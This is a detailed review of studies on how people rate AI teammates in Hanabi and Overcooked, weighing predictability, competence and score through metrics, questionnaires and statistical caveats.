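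$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Suppose Ana gives a hint half the time and discards half the time. If Ben always plays a card after a hint and gives a hint after a discard, her move determines his, and the value is 1 bit. If he chooses between the two regardless of what she did, the value is 0. The metric doesn't measure whether Ben's reply is good, so the value would still be 1 bit if he played the wrong card after every hint.

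A close link between one player's move and the other's reply can still matter a great deal to a human partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed older games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of these, Full and Intentional, choose hints for the action they are meant to prompt from the human, while the third, Outer, gives informative hints without such a plan. When people played a card immediately after a hint, the play failed 30.8 per cent of the time with Outer, compared with 7.6 per cent with Full and 8.3 per cent with Intentional. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards over the whole hand, but they lacked guidance about what to do next. The analysis has no ratings, but a player might understandably prefer Full or Intentional.

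Every correlation in the table shrinks when RandomBot is left out. An invented example shows why one agent can have so much influence. Suppose seven competent agents have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on some metric, their ratings have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, and the two are uncorrelated. Adding an eighth agent with a metric of 2 and a rating of 5 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.82, although the metric is still useless for choosing among the original seven.

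The correlation between inter-algorithm cross-play and ratings likewise falls when RandomBot is excluded, from 0.37 to 0.05. An agent that plays badly with every partner also plays badly with people, and they notice. But among the agents designed to play well, how well an agent played with other programs had almost no relation to its ratings. The figures without RandomBot are more useful to a designer, who would never consider a random partner. They support the paper's claim about variety, but team score predicts ratings better than cross-play does and as well as the measure of discarded playable cards.

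### Throwing away a good card

A move is *dominated* if it is worse than an available alternative whatever the partner does. Suppose the yellow stack has reached 4, the team has three information tokens, and two hints have told an agent that one of its cards is the yellow 5. Playing the card gains the team a point and, because it completes the stack, a token. Discarding it also gains a token, but the only yellow 5 is lost and the best possible score drops to 24. The agent draws the same new card either way, so discarding leaves the team one point worse off whatever the partner does.

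A human partner can spot this mistake without knowing the agent's conventions. They can see the agent's cards and know which hints it has had, and they may have used two tokens to give them. Discarding a yellow 5 can't have a clever reason behind it, as an odd colour hint might. Dominated moves are therefore a plausible cause of low ratings, even when they lose the team very few points.

Discarding a known playable card isn't always worse than playing it, however. Suppose the red stack has reached 1, an agent knows it holds a red 2, and its partner holds the other red 2 and has been told its color and number. The agent may do better to discard its copy, which gains a hint token, and let the partner play the other. If the partner didn't yet know their card was a red 2, the discard would look to them like a blunder. The 2021 participant who complained that the agent threw hinted cards away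 could have seen real mistakes, sound moves of this kind, or both.

The correlation of −0.20 doesn't show whether such discards cause low ratings, since agents that make them may have other faults. In 2021, Siu and colleagues suggested adding logic filters to learned agents to block obvious mistakes. A direct test would be to have people play with the same agent with and without such a filter.

The test would need a second control, a filter that blocks other discards as often as the first filter blocks dominated ones, because blocking any common move disturbs an agent's play. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped a level-5 off-belief agent from making one common type of play that depended heavily on convention, the score fell by 0.39 points. Blocking equally many plays at random lowered the score by 0.27 points, so most of the loss had little to do with the convention.

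### Varied moves and predictable moves

Among the seven agents other than RandomBot, those with higher *action entropy* tended to receive higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.30. Action entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its moves over the available kinds of action. An agent can use many kinds of action and still follow a strict rule, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the view that people want predictable partners.

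Imagine an agent that gives a hint whenever its partner holds a playable card and discards otherwise. If each case comes up half the time, its action entropy is

$$H(A) = -\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 = 1 \text{ bit},$$

the same as for an agent that tosses a coin between hinting and discarding. But anyone who knows the rule and can see the cards will predict the first agent's choice every time, and the second agent's only half the time. If $S$ is the situation, the total variety splits into two parts:

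$$H(A) = I(A;S) + H(A \mid S).$$

The first part is the variety in an agent's actions that depends on the situation, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the situation is known. The rule-following agent has 1 bit of the first and none of the second, while the coin-tosser has the reverse. Both total 1 bit, so a study that records only $H(A)$ can't distinguish them. RandomBot's variety is nearly all of the second kind, which is a good reason to leave it out of this correlation.

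Hanabi adds a complication because the human can't see their own hand. Ben doesn't know whether he holds a playable card, so he can't tell in advance whether the rule-following agent will give him a hint. When the agent discards, Ben learns that none of his cards is playable. He would have learned nothing if he could have predicted the discard from what he already knew. A good Hanabi partner therefore has to follow a fixed rule that Ben knows, but make some moves he can't predict because they depend on cards he can't see.

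A fixed rule doesn't help a player who expects a different one. Suppose the agent's rule determines its next move, and Ben had given that move a probability of $q$. His surprise, in bits, is $-\log_2 q$. If he knows the rule well and gave the move 90 per cent, his surprise is 0.15 bits. If he gave it 10 per cent, his surprise is 3.3 bits, although the agent is equally consistent in both cases. In 2021, the other-play agent used the same fixed policy with the experts who disliked it and the novices who didn't mind it.

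The positive correlation may therefore reflect agents that use the whole range of moves for good reasons. An agent that rarely gives hints, or only hints ranks, would have lower action entropy and tell its partner less. Other-play agents reliably settle on rank hints to tell the partner to play a card, according to Hu and colleagues, whereas agents at the higher off-belief levels end up using colour and rank hints about equally, much like humans. Action entropy also limits instantaneous coordination, because mutual information can't be larger than the entropy of either variable. An agent that almost always does the same thing can't score highly on coordination, so the two metrics may partly measure the same quality.

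None of this shows that players valued variety for its own sake. To find out, researchers would have to measure $H(A \mid S)$, or ask players to predict the agent's next move before seeing it. Sameness clearly helps in some parts of the game. Hu and colleagues remark that human players try to make their discards as predictable as possible, which off-belief learning doesn't capture.

### Many players, few agents

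The study has 241 participants but only eight agents, and each metric from AI-only games is an average with one value per agent. Everyone who played with SmartBot therefore gets the same number for instantaneous coordination. A participant whose partner never discarded a known playable card in their four games is still assigned that agent's average rate of doing so. The correlation therefore can't show whether the people who saw the mistake gave the low ratings.

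More participants make each agent's average rating more precise, but they don't add agents. Without RandomBot, there would be about 420 ratings. If they were all independent, a correlation of 0.33 would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.41, but they come from only seven agents. When a metric has one value per agent, its correlation with individual ratings is

$$r_{\text{individual}} = r_{\text{agent}} \times \sqrt{\text{share of rating variance that lies between agents}},$$

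where $r_{\text{agent}}$ is the correlation with the agents' average ratings, weighted by the number of people who rated each one. Suppose differences between agents make up 15 per cent of the variance, with the rest due to differences between people, deals and moods. Then no such metric could correlate with individual ratings at more than 0.39, and a correlation of 0.33 would mean an agent-level correlation of 0.85. That sounds impressive, but with seven agents its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.98. The metric might be an excellent guide to how people will rate a new agent, or a poor one.

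Fukushima and colleagues had the same problem with seven rule-based agents of their own. The agents' plays failed 0.64 percentage points more often than the literal content of the hints predicted. Based on variation between games, the 95 per cent interval for predicted minus actual failures ran from −0.79 to −0.49, which excludes zero. With the seven agents as the units, it ran from −2.18 to 0.16, and Fukushima and colleagues warn that seven is too few for even that interval to be reliable.

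The seven agents in the ratings study aren't independent examples. Three of them come from off-belief learning, and each higher level of that method builds on the ones below it. Any property these three share will correlate with high ratings, whether or not players care about it. With several metrics and only seven agents, some metrics would probably correlate with the ratings by chance.

The comparison between metrics is also biased against the team score. One person's score over four games depends partly on the luck of the deal, which weakens its correlation with anything else. Luck has far less effect on an average over many AI-only games. So the larger correlation for instantaneous coordination doesn't establish that players care more about coordination than about points.

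### Why SmartBot lost its lead

The similar ratings for SmartBot and the other-play agent are what the 2021 result would lead us to expect if the larger group contained mostly people with little experience of Hanabi. In 2021, novices also rated the two agents similarly, and only experts rated the other-play agent lower. The most direct check would be to compare the ratings from experienced and inexperienced players who played with these two agents.

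Other evidence suggests that experience matters. In a small test with people, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) found that AI partners tended to work better with non-experts, while experts did clearly better with other experts. That result concerns scores, but experts who lose points with an AI partner have more reason to complain about it.

Experts also use conventions that these agents lack. One of them, the *finesse*, uses a hint about one card to tell the partner to play a different card from an agreed position in the hand. Ana might point to a 2 that can't be played yet, to tell Ben that the 1 it needs is in that position. In the online games that Fukushima and Puphal studied, players sometimes played a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal information, these plays had a 69.6 per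 cent chance of failure, but only 5.7 per cent failed. The off-belief agents almost never make such plays, even at level 5. A beginner wouldn't notice that the finesse was missing, but if an expert tried one, an off-belief partner would probably ignore it. A group like the one from 2021 might therefore rate the off-belief agents lower.

Besides experience, the other agent a person played with may have affected the 2025 ratings. In 2021 SmartBot did best in the direct comparison, which everyone could make because everyone had played with both agents. In 2025, a person who rated SmartBot may have had RandomBot or a level-4 off-belief agent as the other partner, and either could have shifted their idea of a good partner. If the pairs were evenly spread, only about nine of the 241 players met both SmartBot and the other-play agent, which is too few to repeat the direct comparison.

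## Hanabi with a human partner as the yardstick

The two experiments by Siu and colleagues compared AI agents only with each other, so they can't show how far even a well-liked agent falls short of a human teammate. In 2026, Attig and colleagues added a comparison with humans by having 94 students play Hanabi with another person as well as with two agents. On average, the students rated the rule-based agent, Piers, almost as highly as the human partner, and rated the learned agent, Rainbow, far lower. But Rainbow may well have been a much worse player than Piers, and the paper reports no game scores.

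Each student played two games with each partner through a web interface that allowed no communication beyond the game's own hints. Students played with a person in one session and with both agents in another, and the researchers varied the order. After each pair of games, the researchers told the student whether the partner had been a person or an AI, then handed out the questionnaires.

So the students were told what their partner was after they played with it but before they rated it. This could have shifted the comparison between the human and Piers in either direction, since people might be kinder to a human or give a machine extra credit for doing better than expected. It matters less for the comparison between Piers and Rainbow, because the students knew that both were AI agents. Without being told, some students would probably have guessed wrong about whether their partner was human.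 Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2019 Hanabi study by Liang and colleagues in which 41 per cent of participants thought an agent that relied on implied meaning was human, compared with 24 per cent for a baseline agent.

### Piers and Rainbow

*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) describes Piers, an agent that works through an ordered list of rules. Piers plays a card if it is more than 60 per cent likely to be playable. In the last round, if the team has more than one life left, Piers plays its most promising card anyway to try for an extra point. It gives hints about useless cards only when the team has fewer than four information tokens.

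Suppose no stack has been started and a student points to Piers's only red card and says "red". Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if Piers can see no other red cards, this one has a 30 per cent chance of being playable. Piers doesn't play it, which will frustrate a player who uses colour hints to mean "play this". But if the student then says "1", the chance rises to 100 per cent and Piers plays the card. After seeing this a few times, even a beginner could work out what information Piers needs before it plays a card.

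Piers averages about 17 points with a copy of itself, compared with almost 23 for SmartBot. But it doesn't depend on a familiar partner. Its averages with four other rule-based agents that play sensibly range from 13.7 to 17.2 points.

Rainbow is a neural network that estimates how many points each available move will lead to and picks the move with the highest estimate. The version that Canaan and colleagues trained receives 658 yes-or-no facts about the game, including what the hints have revealed so far, but no record of past moves except the last one. They point out that it therefore lacks the memory to recognise a partner's habits and adapt to them.

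Canaan and colleagues first trained five Rainbow agents separately in self-play. Agents from different runs averaged between 18.3 and 19.3 points with each other, so they had found compatible strategies without other-play. They still did very badly with rule-based partners.

The Rainbow agent that the students met had learned by playing with Piers. That kind of training has the opposite weakness. Canaan and colleagues found that Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners scored reasonably well with those partners but badly with copies of themselves. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, a second paper by Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), reports that most such agents play well only with partners they met in training, although training with one partner produced a much more general policy. Attig and colleagues mention only the poor play with unfamiliar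 partners, and they expected it from their Rainbow agent too.

### Joint activity and the two questionnaires

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale draws on joint activity theory, an account of coordination by Gary Klein and others. According to the theory, a successful team needs three things. *Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions the partners share. *Mutual predictability* means each can accurately anticipate what the other will do. *Directability* means each can influence the other's actions as conditions change.

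In this theory, predictability depends on what both partners know. If Ana and Ben both take a colour hint in Hanabi to mean "play this", they have common ground, so Ben can anticipate when Ana will use such a hint and Ana can anticipate how he'll respond. Ben is directable if Ana can use a hint to stop him discarding a card the team needs.

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Matthew Johnson turned the theory into eight characteristics of a good agent, such as making its intentions obvious and responding to guidance. Attig and colleagues rewrote these as 15 statements in everyday language, each starting with "I had the feeling that", and later dropped one that worked poorly. Participants rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). One of the eight characteristics, reliability, covers both predictability and dependability, and the questionnaire has a separate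 statement for each.

The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements in three groups, about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), the partner ("The agent supported me") and the participant ("I supported the agent"). It draws on evolutionary theories in which cooperating means giving something up so that somebody else benefits, and on philosophical accounts of shared goals. Attig and colleagues include the participant's contribution because they think people can't feel part of a team if only the partner contributes.

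In *More than Task Performance* (2024), Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues had tried out early versions of both questionnaires in a Hanabi pilot. Preliminary results suggested that people would rate a rule-based agent and a learned one differently.

### The ratings

The table gives the mean cooperativity ratings from the 2026 study, with five of the individual statements.

| Statement about the partner | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
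|---|---|---|---|
| It was predictable in different situations | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| It made clear what it wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| It was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| It could incorporate information I shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| It could detect difficulties on the way to the goal | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Whole scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Attig and colleagues report an effect size of $d = 1.22$ for the difference between Piers and Rainbow, 1.23 for the human and Rainbow, and 0.23 for the human and Piers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All three differences are statistically significant. If the differences between each student's ratings follow a bell curve, the test statistics imply that roughly 88 per cent of the students rated Piers above Rainbow, but only about 60 per cent rated the human above Piers.

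Predictability was the only one of the 14 statements on which the human partner did not score higher than Piers, so people's preference for the human must have come from something else. The largest gap was on detecting difficulties. The predictability rating of 3.7 is also barely above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so a partner doesn't need to seem especially predictable to get a good overall rating.

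Students also gave Piers 3.9 on the statement that they could influence how it proceeded, although its rules never change. Piers responds to hints, which the students apparently counted as influence, so high ratings on such statements don't show that an agent adapts to its partner.

The teaming results were similar. On the three statements about the team, the human averaged 4.7, Piers 4.4 and Rainbow 2.8. On those about the partner, the averages were 4.4, 3.9 and 2.4. But the students rated their own contribution about the same with every partner, at 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6. These self-ratings make up a third of the total teaming score, so they narrow the gap between the agents in the totals, which were 4.5 for the human, 4.3 for Piers and 3.3 for Rainbow. The difference between the human's and Piers's totals was not statistically significant.

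Students who considered Rainbow less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (correlation −0.36). Attig and colleagues suspect that people see themselves as cooperative whatever happens, and note that Hanabi players have little opportunity not to cooperate. In the Hanabi games, answers to the three statements about the participant were also not very consistent with one another, so the self-ratings are the least reliable part of the results.

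### An agent trained for a different partner

Rainbow's low ratings could come from unpredictable play, bad play or both. Its training makes bad play likely. When Piers has plenty of tokens, its hints tend to point to playable cards, so an agent that trains only with Piers could learn to play whatever card a hint points to. If a student then points to a 5 to stop Rainbow from discarding it, Rainbow might play the 5 and lose a life. That move would be both surprising and harmful, so the student would have good reason to rate Rainbow lower on predictability and competence.

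This is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't describe individual games. Game scores would help show how badly Rainbow played, but the 2026 paper gives none for the three partners, and the pilot's abstract describes only the ratings. Attig and colleagues recommend that future studies compare the questionnaires with task performance and error rates. Without the scores, their results can't count as another case of people preferring a predictable partner to one that scored as well.

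Attig and colleagues wanted to know whether their questionnaires could distinguish good partners from bad ones, not to provide such a case, so it made sense to include an agent they expected to be bad. They predicted that people would rate Rainbow lowest, partly because its strategies are harder to interpret and partly because agents of this kind make more mistakes with unfamiliar partners. The results fit both explanations equally well.

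The ratings on individual statements suggest that Rainbow seemed unhelpful at least as much as it seemed unpredictable. If its main fault was that students couldn't anticipate its moves, the gap between the agents should be largest on predictability. That gap is 1.4 points, the same as the average across the 14 statements. The gap is larger on dependability (1.9 points) and on incorporating shared information, pointing out the most important information and trying to solve problems (1.7 each). However, a player who has lost patience with a partner may give it low marks on everything, so small differences between statements are weak evidence.

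### Competence and predictability in the same ratings

Attig and colleagues also had participants rate how competent each partner seemed and, for the AI systems, how transparent, understandable and predictable they were. Cooperativity correlated at 0.74 with perceived competence and 0.68 with perceived transparency and predictability, averaged over the Hanabi games and a separate chatbot study. The Hanabi results don't show that competence matters even slightly more. Both correlations were 0.76 for Piers, while for Rainbow they were 0.67 with competence and 0.62 with transparency and predictability.

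To separate the two influences, we would need to know how closely the competence and transparency ratings were correlated with each other, which the paper doesn't report. Call that correlation $c$, and let $r = 0.76$ be the correlation that each of them has with cooperativity for Piers. The correlation between cooperativity and either rating, with the other held constant, is then

$$\frac{r - rc}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-c^2)}}.$$

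If $c$ is 0.6, this comes to 0.58, and each rating provides a good deal of information about cooperativity that the other doesn't. If $c$ is 0.9, it falls to 0.27, and the two ratings are largely interchangeable. The result is the same for competence and transparency at any value of $c$, so the figures for Piers give no reason to favour either.

Some of the correlation between cooperativity and transparency comes from the questionnaires themselves, because the predictability statement and three others on the cooperativity scale resemble questions about transparency. The students also filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, which Attig and colleagues warn may have inflated the correlations. And each of these correlations compares different people's ratings of the same partner, so they show that students who thought Piers was more competent also found it more cooperative, but not why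 the group as a whole preferred Piers to Rainbow.

One result suggests that people can tell predictability and cooperativity apart. For Rainbow, the predictability statement correlated at only 0.45 with the rest of the cooperativity scale, the lowest of the 14 statements, compared with 0.71 for Piers. Some students may have learned what Rainbow would do and disliked it anyway, for instance if it kept ignoring the same kind of hint.

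A better test would use two versions of the same agent. Canaan and colleagues mention that some rule-based agents choose at random when several hints would satisfy a rule, while others always prefer colours or always prefer ranks. Researchers could build one version of Piers that chooses at random and another that always prefers colour hints. The second would be easier to predict, and if the two earned similar scores with people, a difference in ratings would be hard to attribute to skill.

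## Overcooked: when the higher-scoring learned partner is also preferred

In Overcooked and similar cooking games, people have usually preferred the learned partner that helped them score the most. These studies compare several learned agents, one of which clearly outscores the rest. In the 2021 Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues instead compared a learned agent with a rule-based one that scored about as well, and people preferred the rule-based one. The results are compatible, because someone who likes the best of three learned partners might like a simple scripted one even more.

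### Fictitious co-play

An agent trained in self-play only practices with a partner that has the same skill and habits as itself. Strouse, McKee and colleagues proposed a remedy, *fictitious co-play*, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021).

The designers first train several agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they settle into different habits. They save a copy of each agent near the start of training, another partway through and another at the end. The earliest copies barely know how to cook, and the last ones are experts. The designers then freeze all the copies and train a new agent, which gets a randomly chosen copy as its partner in each game. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, built such a pool from eight self-play runs, which gives 24 partners.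 If $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{24}$ are the frozen partners, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score

$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{k=1}^{24} J(\pi, \pi_k).$$

An agent trained only with expert copies could learn to wait at the pot for the third onion, because an expert reliably brings it. Training also includes weak early copies, which may never bring it. Waiting then earns nothing, so the agent learns to fetch the onion itself, which is also what a human beginner needs it to do.

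Strouse and colleagues had people play with the fictitious co-play agent and with three others. One had trained through self-play, one came from a group of agents that had learned by playing with each other, and one had trained with a model of human play built from human data. People scored more with the fictitious co-play agent than with any of the others, and they also preferred it, even though its training used no human data.

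The pool only covers the habits that its self-play runs produced. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested fictitious co-play in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four destinations, which they can do in $4! = 24$ ways. Its agents averaged 987 points with copies of themselves but only 236 with agents from other training runs. The agent that kept adding onions while its human partner wanted tomato soup probably had a similar gap in its training. Much of the later work tries to fill such gaps by widening the range of training partners or by helping the agent work out what its current partner is doing.

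### An agent that keeps track of a hidden partner

Yang and colleagues tested their agent, PIP, in Burrito-PO, a game similar to Overcooked. The cooks chop and grill meat, boil rice, assemble burritos, wash plates and put out fires. Each cook sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares around them, so their partner is often out of sight.

They compared PIP with two other learned agents, GAMMA and GOAT. GAMMA trains with simulated partners. A network first learns from recorded games to sum up a partner's style in a short list of numbers, and new random numbers then produce new partners. GOAT uses the same generator but looks for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. For a simulated partner $p$ and the agent $c$, it seeks a large value of

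$$J(p,p) - J(p,c),$$

which means a partner that does well with a copy of itself but badly with the agent. A partner that is merely hopeless does badly with both, so the difference is small and GOAT has no reason to choose it.

PIP also trains with simulated partners, but it has a separate memory for estimating where the unseen partner is and what they will do. One estimate covers the partner's next nine moves and gives the most weight to the nearest ones. Another covers later moves, to capture more lasting habits. In training, the program corrects these estimates using the partner's true positions and moves, but during play the agent has only its own view.

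The 66 participants each played one two-minute game with each agent, in random order and without knowing which agent was which. They filled in a seven-point questionnaire after each game and ranked the three agents at the end.

| | PIP | GAMMA | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 476 | 356 | 370 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 48 | 10 | 8 |
| Predictability | 4.83 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Adaptability | 4.89 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
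| How well the roles fit together | 4.35 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| Overall rating | 5.27 | 3.45 | 3.18 |

PIP beat both rivals by statistically significant margins on the score, the ranking and all six rating scales (the table leaves out two), even after a correction for multiple tests. A delivery earns 20 points plus 20 for each ingredient and sometimes a tip, and the game splits the total between the two players. PIP's lead of 106 to 120 points therefore amounts to at most about three extra burritos, yet the ranking was very lopsided in its favor.

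People also found the preferred agent the most predictable, so the result doesn't show that they stop caring about predictability once the score is high enough. Nor can predictability be identified from the ratings as the reason for the preference, because PIP led GAMMA by 1.5 points on predictability and by similar amounts, between 1.3 and 1.8 points, on the other five scales. Players may rate everything about a partner more highly after a good game.

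PIP was rated highly predictable even though nothing in its training rewards it for being easy to predict. It learns to anticipate its partner, and in this game that may also make it easier for the partner to anticipate. If an agent predicts that the human is about to deliver a burrito, it can start on the next order, which is probably what the human expects.

The human study tested only the complete agent, so it can't show whether participants were responding to its estimates of the partner, its better training partners, or the combination. In tests with other programs in an open kitchen, GAMMA scored 163 points. Adding only PIP's improved partner generator raised the score to 182, adding only the estimates of the partner raised it to 183, and adding both raised it to 249.

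### Unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens

Most of these agents train in the same kitchen where people later test them. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single agent in self-play across a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens, a method called cross-environment cooperation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined this with fictitious co-play in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained several such agents, saved early, middle and late copies, and then trained a new agent with these partners in many kitchens. The new agent, CECP, also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move.

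The researchers recruited 73 people online and assigned each to one of two narrow kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played a 200-step game with each of six learned agents, in random order. For each training method, they picked at random from eight separately trained agents, so the results don't depend on one lucky training run.

People scored significantly more with CECP than with any of the other five partners, even though four of those had trained in the kitchen used for the test and CECP had not.

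After each game, participants rated several statements about the agent from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues report these results for five of the statements.

| Statement | CECP compared with the other agents |
|---|---|
| It adapted to me when making decisions | Higher |
| It frequently got in my way | Lower |
| Its behaviour was frustrating | Lower |
| It was consistent in its actions | No advantage claimed |
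| Its actions were human-like | No advantage claimed |

Consistency is the closest of these to predictability. If CECP had no real advantage in consistency, people can apparently find a partner more adaptive and less annoying without finding it more consistent. That would match the distinction between how consistent an agent is and how well it fits someone's plans. For example, a cook that always takes the shortest route to the pot is very consistent, but it will keep walking into anyone who uses the same corridor.

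As with Piers in Hanabi, a high rating doesn't show that an agent adapts. But Zhang and colleagues also tested whether CECP really does, by comparing what it did in the same situation with partners at different stages of training. Let $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ be the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with a partner at stage $z$ (early, middle or late), and $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ the average over the three stages. They measured

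$$I(A;Z \mid S=s) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{z}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s,z)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s,z)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

This measure is zero if the agent does the same thing with every kind of partner. It was higher than chance in all five standard kitchens and for all eight versions of the agent.

In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and CECP is carrying an onion. With a well-trained partner, CECP tends to use the right-hand pot, which is closer, since the partner will reliably bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to go to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. CECP is therefore adaptive, although its policy stays fixed during play. These partners were programs, and the evidence with people is looser. The agent's internal estimate of a player's skill roughly tracked the player's reported experience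 with Overcooked.

More varied training partners don't fully explain the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each method's partner pool would act in the same situation. Averaged over the five kitchens, this difference was 0.43 for CoMeDi (the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*), 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.30 for CECP. But people scored higher with CECP than with CoMeDi.

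### Two people and one agent

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) extended Overcooked to three cooks to compare an AI teammate with a human one in the same game. Of the 30 participants, ten played alone with an agent and 20 played in pairs with an agent. Everyone played in three kitchens with three learned agents: GAMMA, MEP and the researchers' own. MEP is a variant of fictitious co-play that rewards the agents in the pool for acting differently from one another.

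Their agent tries to steer the team towards ways of working that have scored well before. The researchers trained five teams of agents and gave each team $m$ a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1. Another network looks at the last 20 steps of play and estimates the probability $p(m)$ that they came from each team. The estimated quality of the current play is

$$Q = \sum_{m=1}^{5} p(m)\,S(m),$$

and in training the agent gets a bonus if $Q$ is higher ten steps later. Suppose one team has a quality of 0.9 and another 0.3. If the current play resembles both equally, $Q$ is 0.6. If ten steps later it looks 80 per cent like the better team and 20 per cent like the other, $Q$ has risen to 0.78. The agent gets the same bonus whether the improvement comes from its own behaviour or from its partner's.

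The steering agent scored significantly more than both MEP and GAMMA in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In the two-player version of a kitchen called Pipeline, where ingredients pass along a chain, people averaged 251 points with the steering agent, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, the averages were 479, 435 and 423.

With only ten people or pairs in each comparison, these tests could detect only fairly consistent differences. The strongest result is the comparison with GAMMA in Pipeline, which has a corrected $p$-value of 0.0039. If the test was two-sided, that is the lowest value possible with ten people, and it means all ten scored more with the steering agent. The other three significant results had $p$-values between 0.035 and 0.039. Sheng and Paleja corrected for the two comparisons within each kitchen but not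 for all six settings, and a strict correction for all six would leave only the GAMMA result in Pipeline significant.

Participants also rated fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance. Sheng and Paleja say that people generally viewed the steering agent more favourably than the other two on several of these measures, but they report no significance tests for the ratings. Participants filled in one questionnaire per agent after playing in all three kitchens. Someone who scored well with an agent in Pipeline and badly elsewhere would give a single rating for all three kitchens, so the study can't link the higher scores to the ratings.

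### When ratings don't follow the score

In the three-player games, people trusted their human teammate more than their AI teammate, even though all three shared the same score, so team score can't explain the difference. The human teammate may have contributed more of the points, or participants may find it easier to trust another person. Nearly all the pairs of human teammates played in the same room, and although they weren't allowed to talk, the researchers didn't control gestures or glances. Participants also knew which teammate was human.

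One trust statement describes the teammate's actions as "reliable and predictable". A participant who thought the agent was predictable but not very useful would have had no good way to answer. So a lower trust rating for the AI doesn't necessarily mean people found it harder to predict.

Of the two losing agents in the study by Yang and colleagues, GOAT scored slightly more than GAMMA, but people rated it lower on all six scales, and two fewer people ranked it first. The score difference is only 15 points, with a standard error of about 27 if we treat the two averages as independent, so it could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the rating differences between these two agents were significant. The safest reading is that people saw GAMMA and GOAT as about equal.

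These exceptions are much weaker than the Hanabi cases. Nobody reported a case like that of Participant 20, who scored twice as much with one agent but strongly preferred the other. Averages could still hide such cases. In Yang and colleagues' study, 18 of the 66 participants ranked an agent other than PIP first. Some may have scored less with PIP, while others may have scored more with it and still disliked it. Comparing each person's favourite agent with the one they scored highest with would separate the two groups.

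### Who ran the comparisons

In most of these studies, the people who designed the winning agent also ran the experiment. They chose the kitchens and the rival agents, and often trained the rivals themselves. Small choices can favour the new method, though this doesn't make the results wrong. Kang and colleagues, for instance, tuned their own agent separately for each game but ran earlier methods according to the official implementations. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the agent from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* outperforms both GAMMA and MEP, but they left it out because its hand-designed high-level actions would give it extra knowledge of the task.

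Yang and colleagues tested PIP in a game that hides the partner, and compared it with rivals that have no dedicated way of tracking a hidden partner. That is a reasonable test of their idea, but it also favours their agent. They did check whether PIP's larger network could explain its advantage. Enlarging GAMMA's network to a similar size lowered its score with other programs from 163 to 146, and adding simple predictions of the partner to GAMMA's original network lowered it to 89. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the kitchens favoured the rivals, most of which had trained in them.

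This problem affects the ratings less when participants don't know which agent is the new one. The researchers may have chosen weak agents for comparison, but a blinded participant's preference between the agents is still genuine.

Some studies have no human ratings to compare with the score. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent in which one part chooses a skill and another carries it out. They report that it outperforms earlier agents when paired with programs that imitate human players. Tests with such programs can measure how many soups a team delivers, but not whether a person would enjoy working with the agent.

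A more basic limitation is that none of these human studies included a rule-based cook. People preferred a good learned agent to worse ones, which is compatible with the Hanabi studies. It remains untested what they would choose if a scripted cook delivered as many soups as PIP or CECP. In a simple kitchen, a cook that always walks clockwise and fills the emptiest pot might do quite well, and a player could learn its routine in under a minute.

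### Why a kitchen may differ from Hanabi

Overcooked does have private conventions. When Zhang and colleagues started each agent in their training pool in the same corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some went clockwise and others anticlockwise. Neither direction is better, so each agent's choice is as arbitrary as the meaning of "red" in a Hanabi code. But a human can see which way the agent is walking after a step or two and follow, while a Hanabi player who gets a strange hint may not find out what it meant until the card has been played or discarded.

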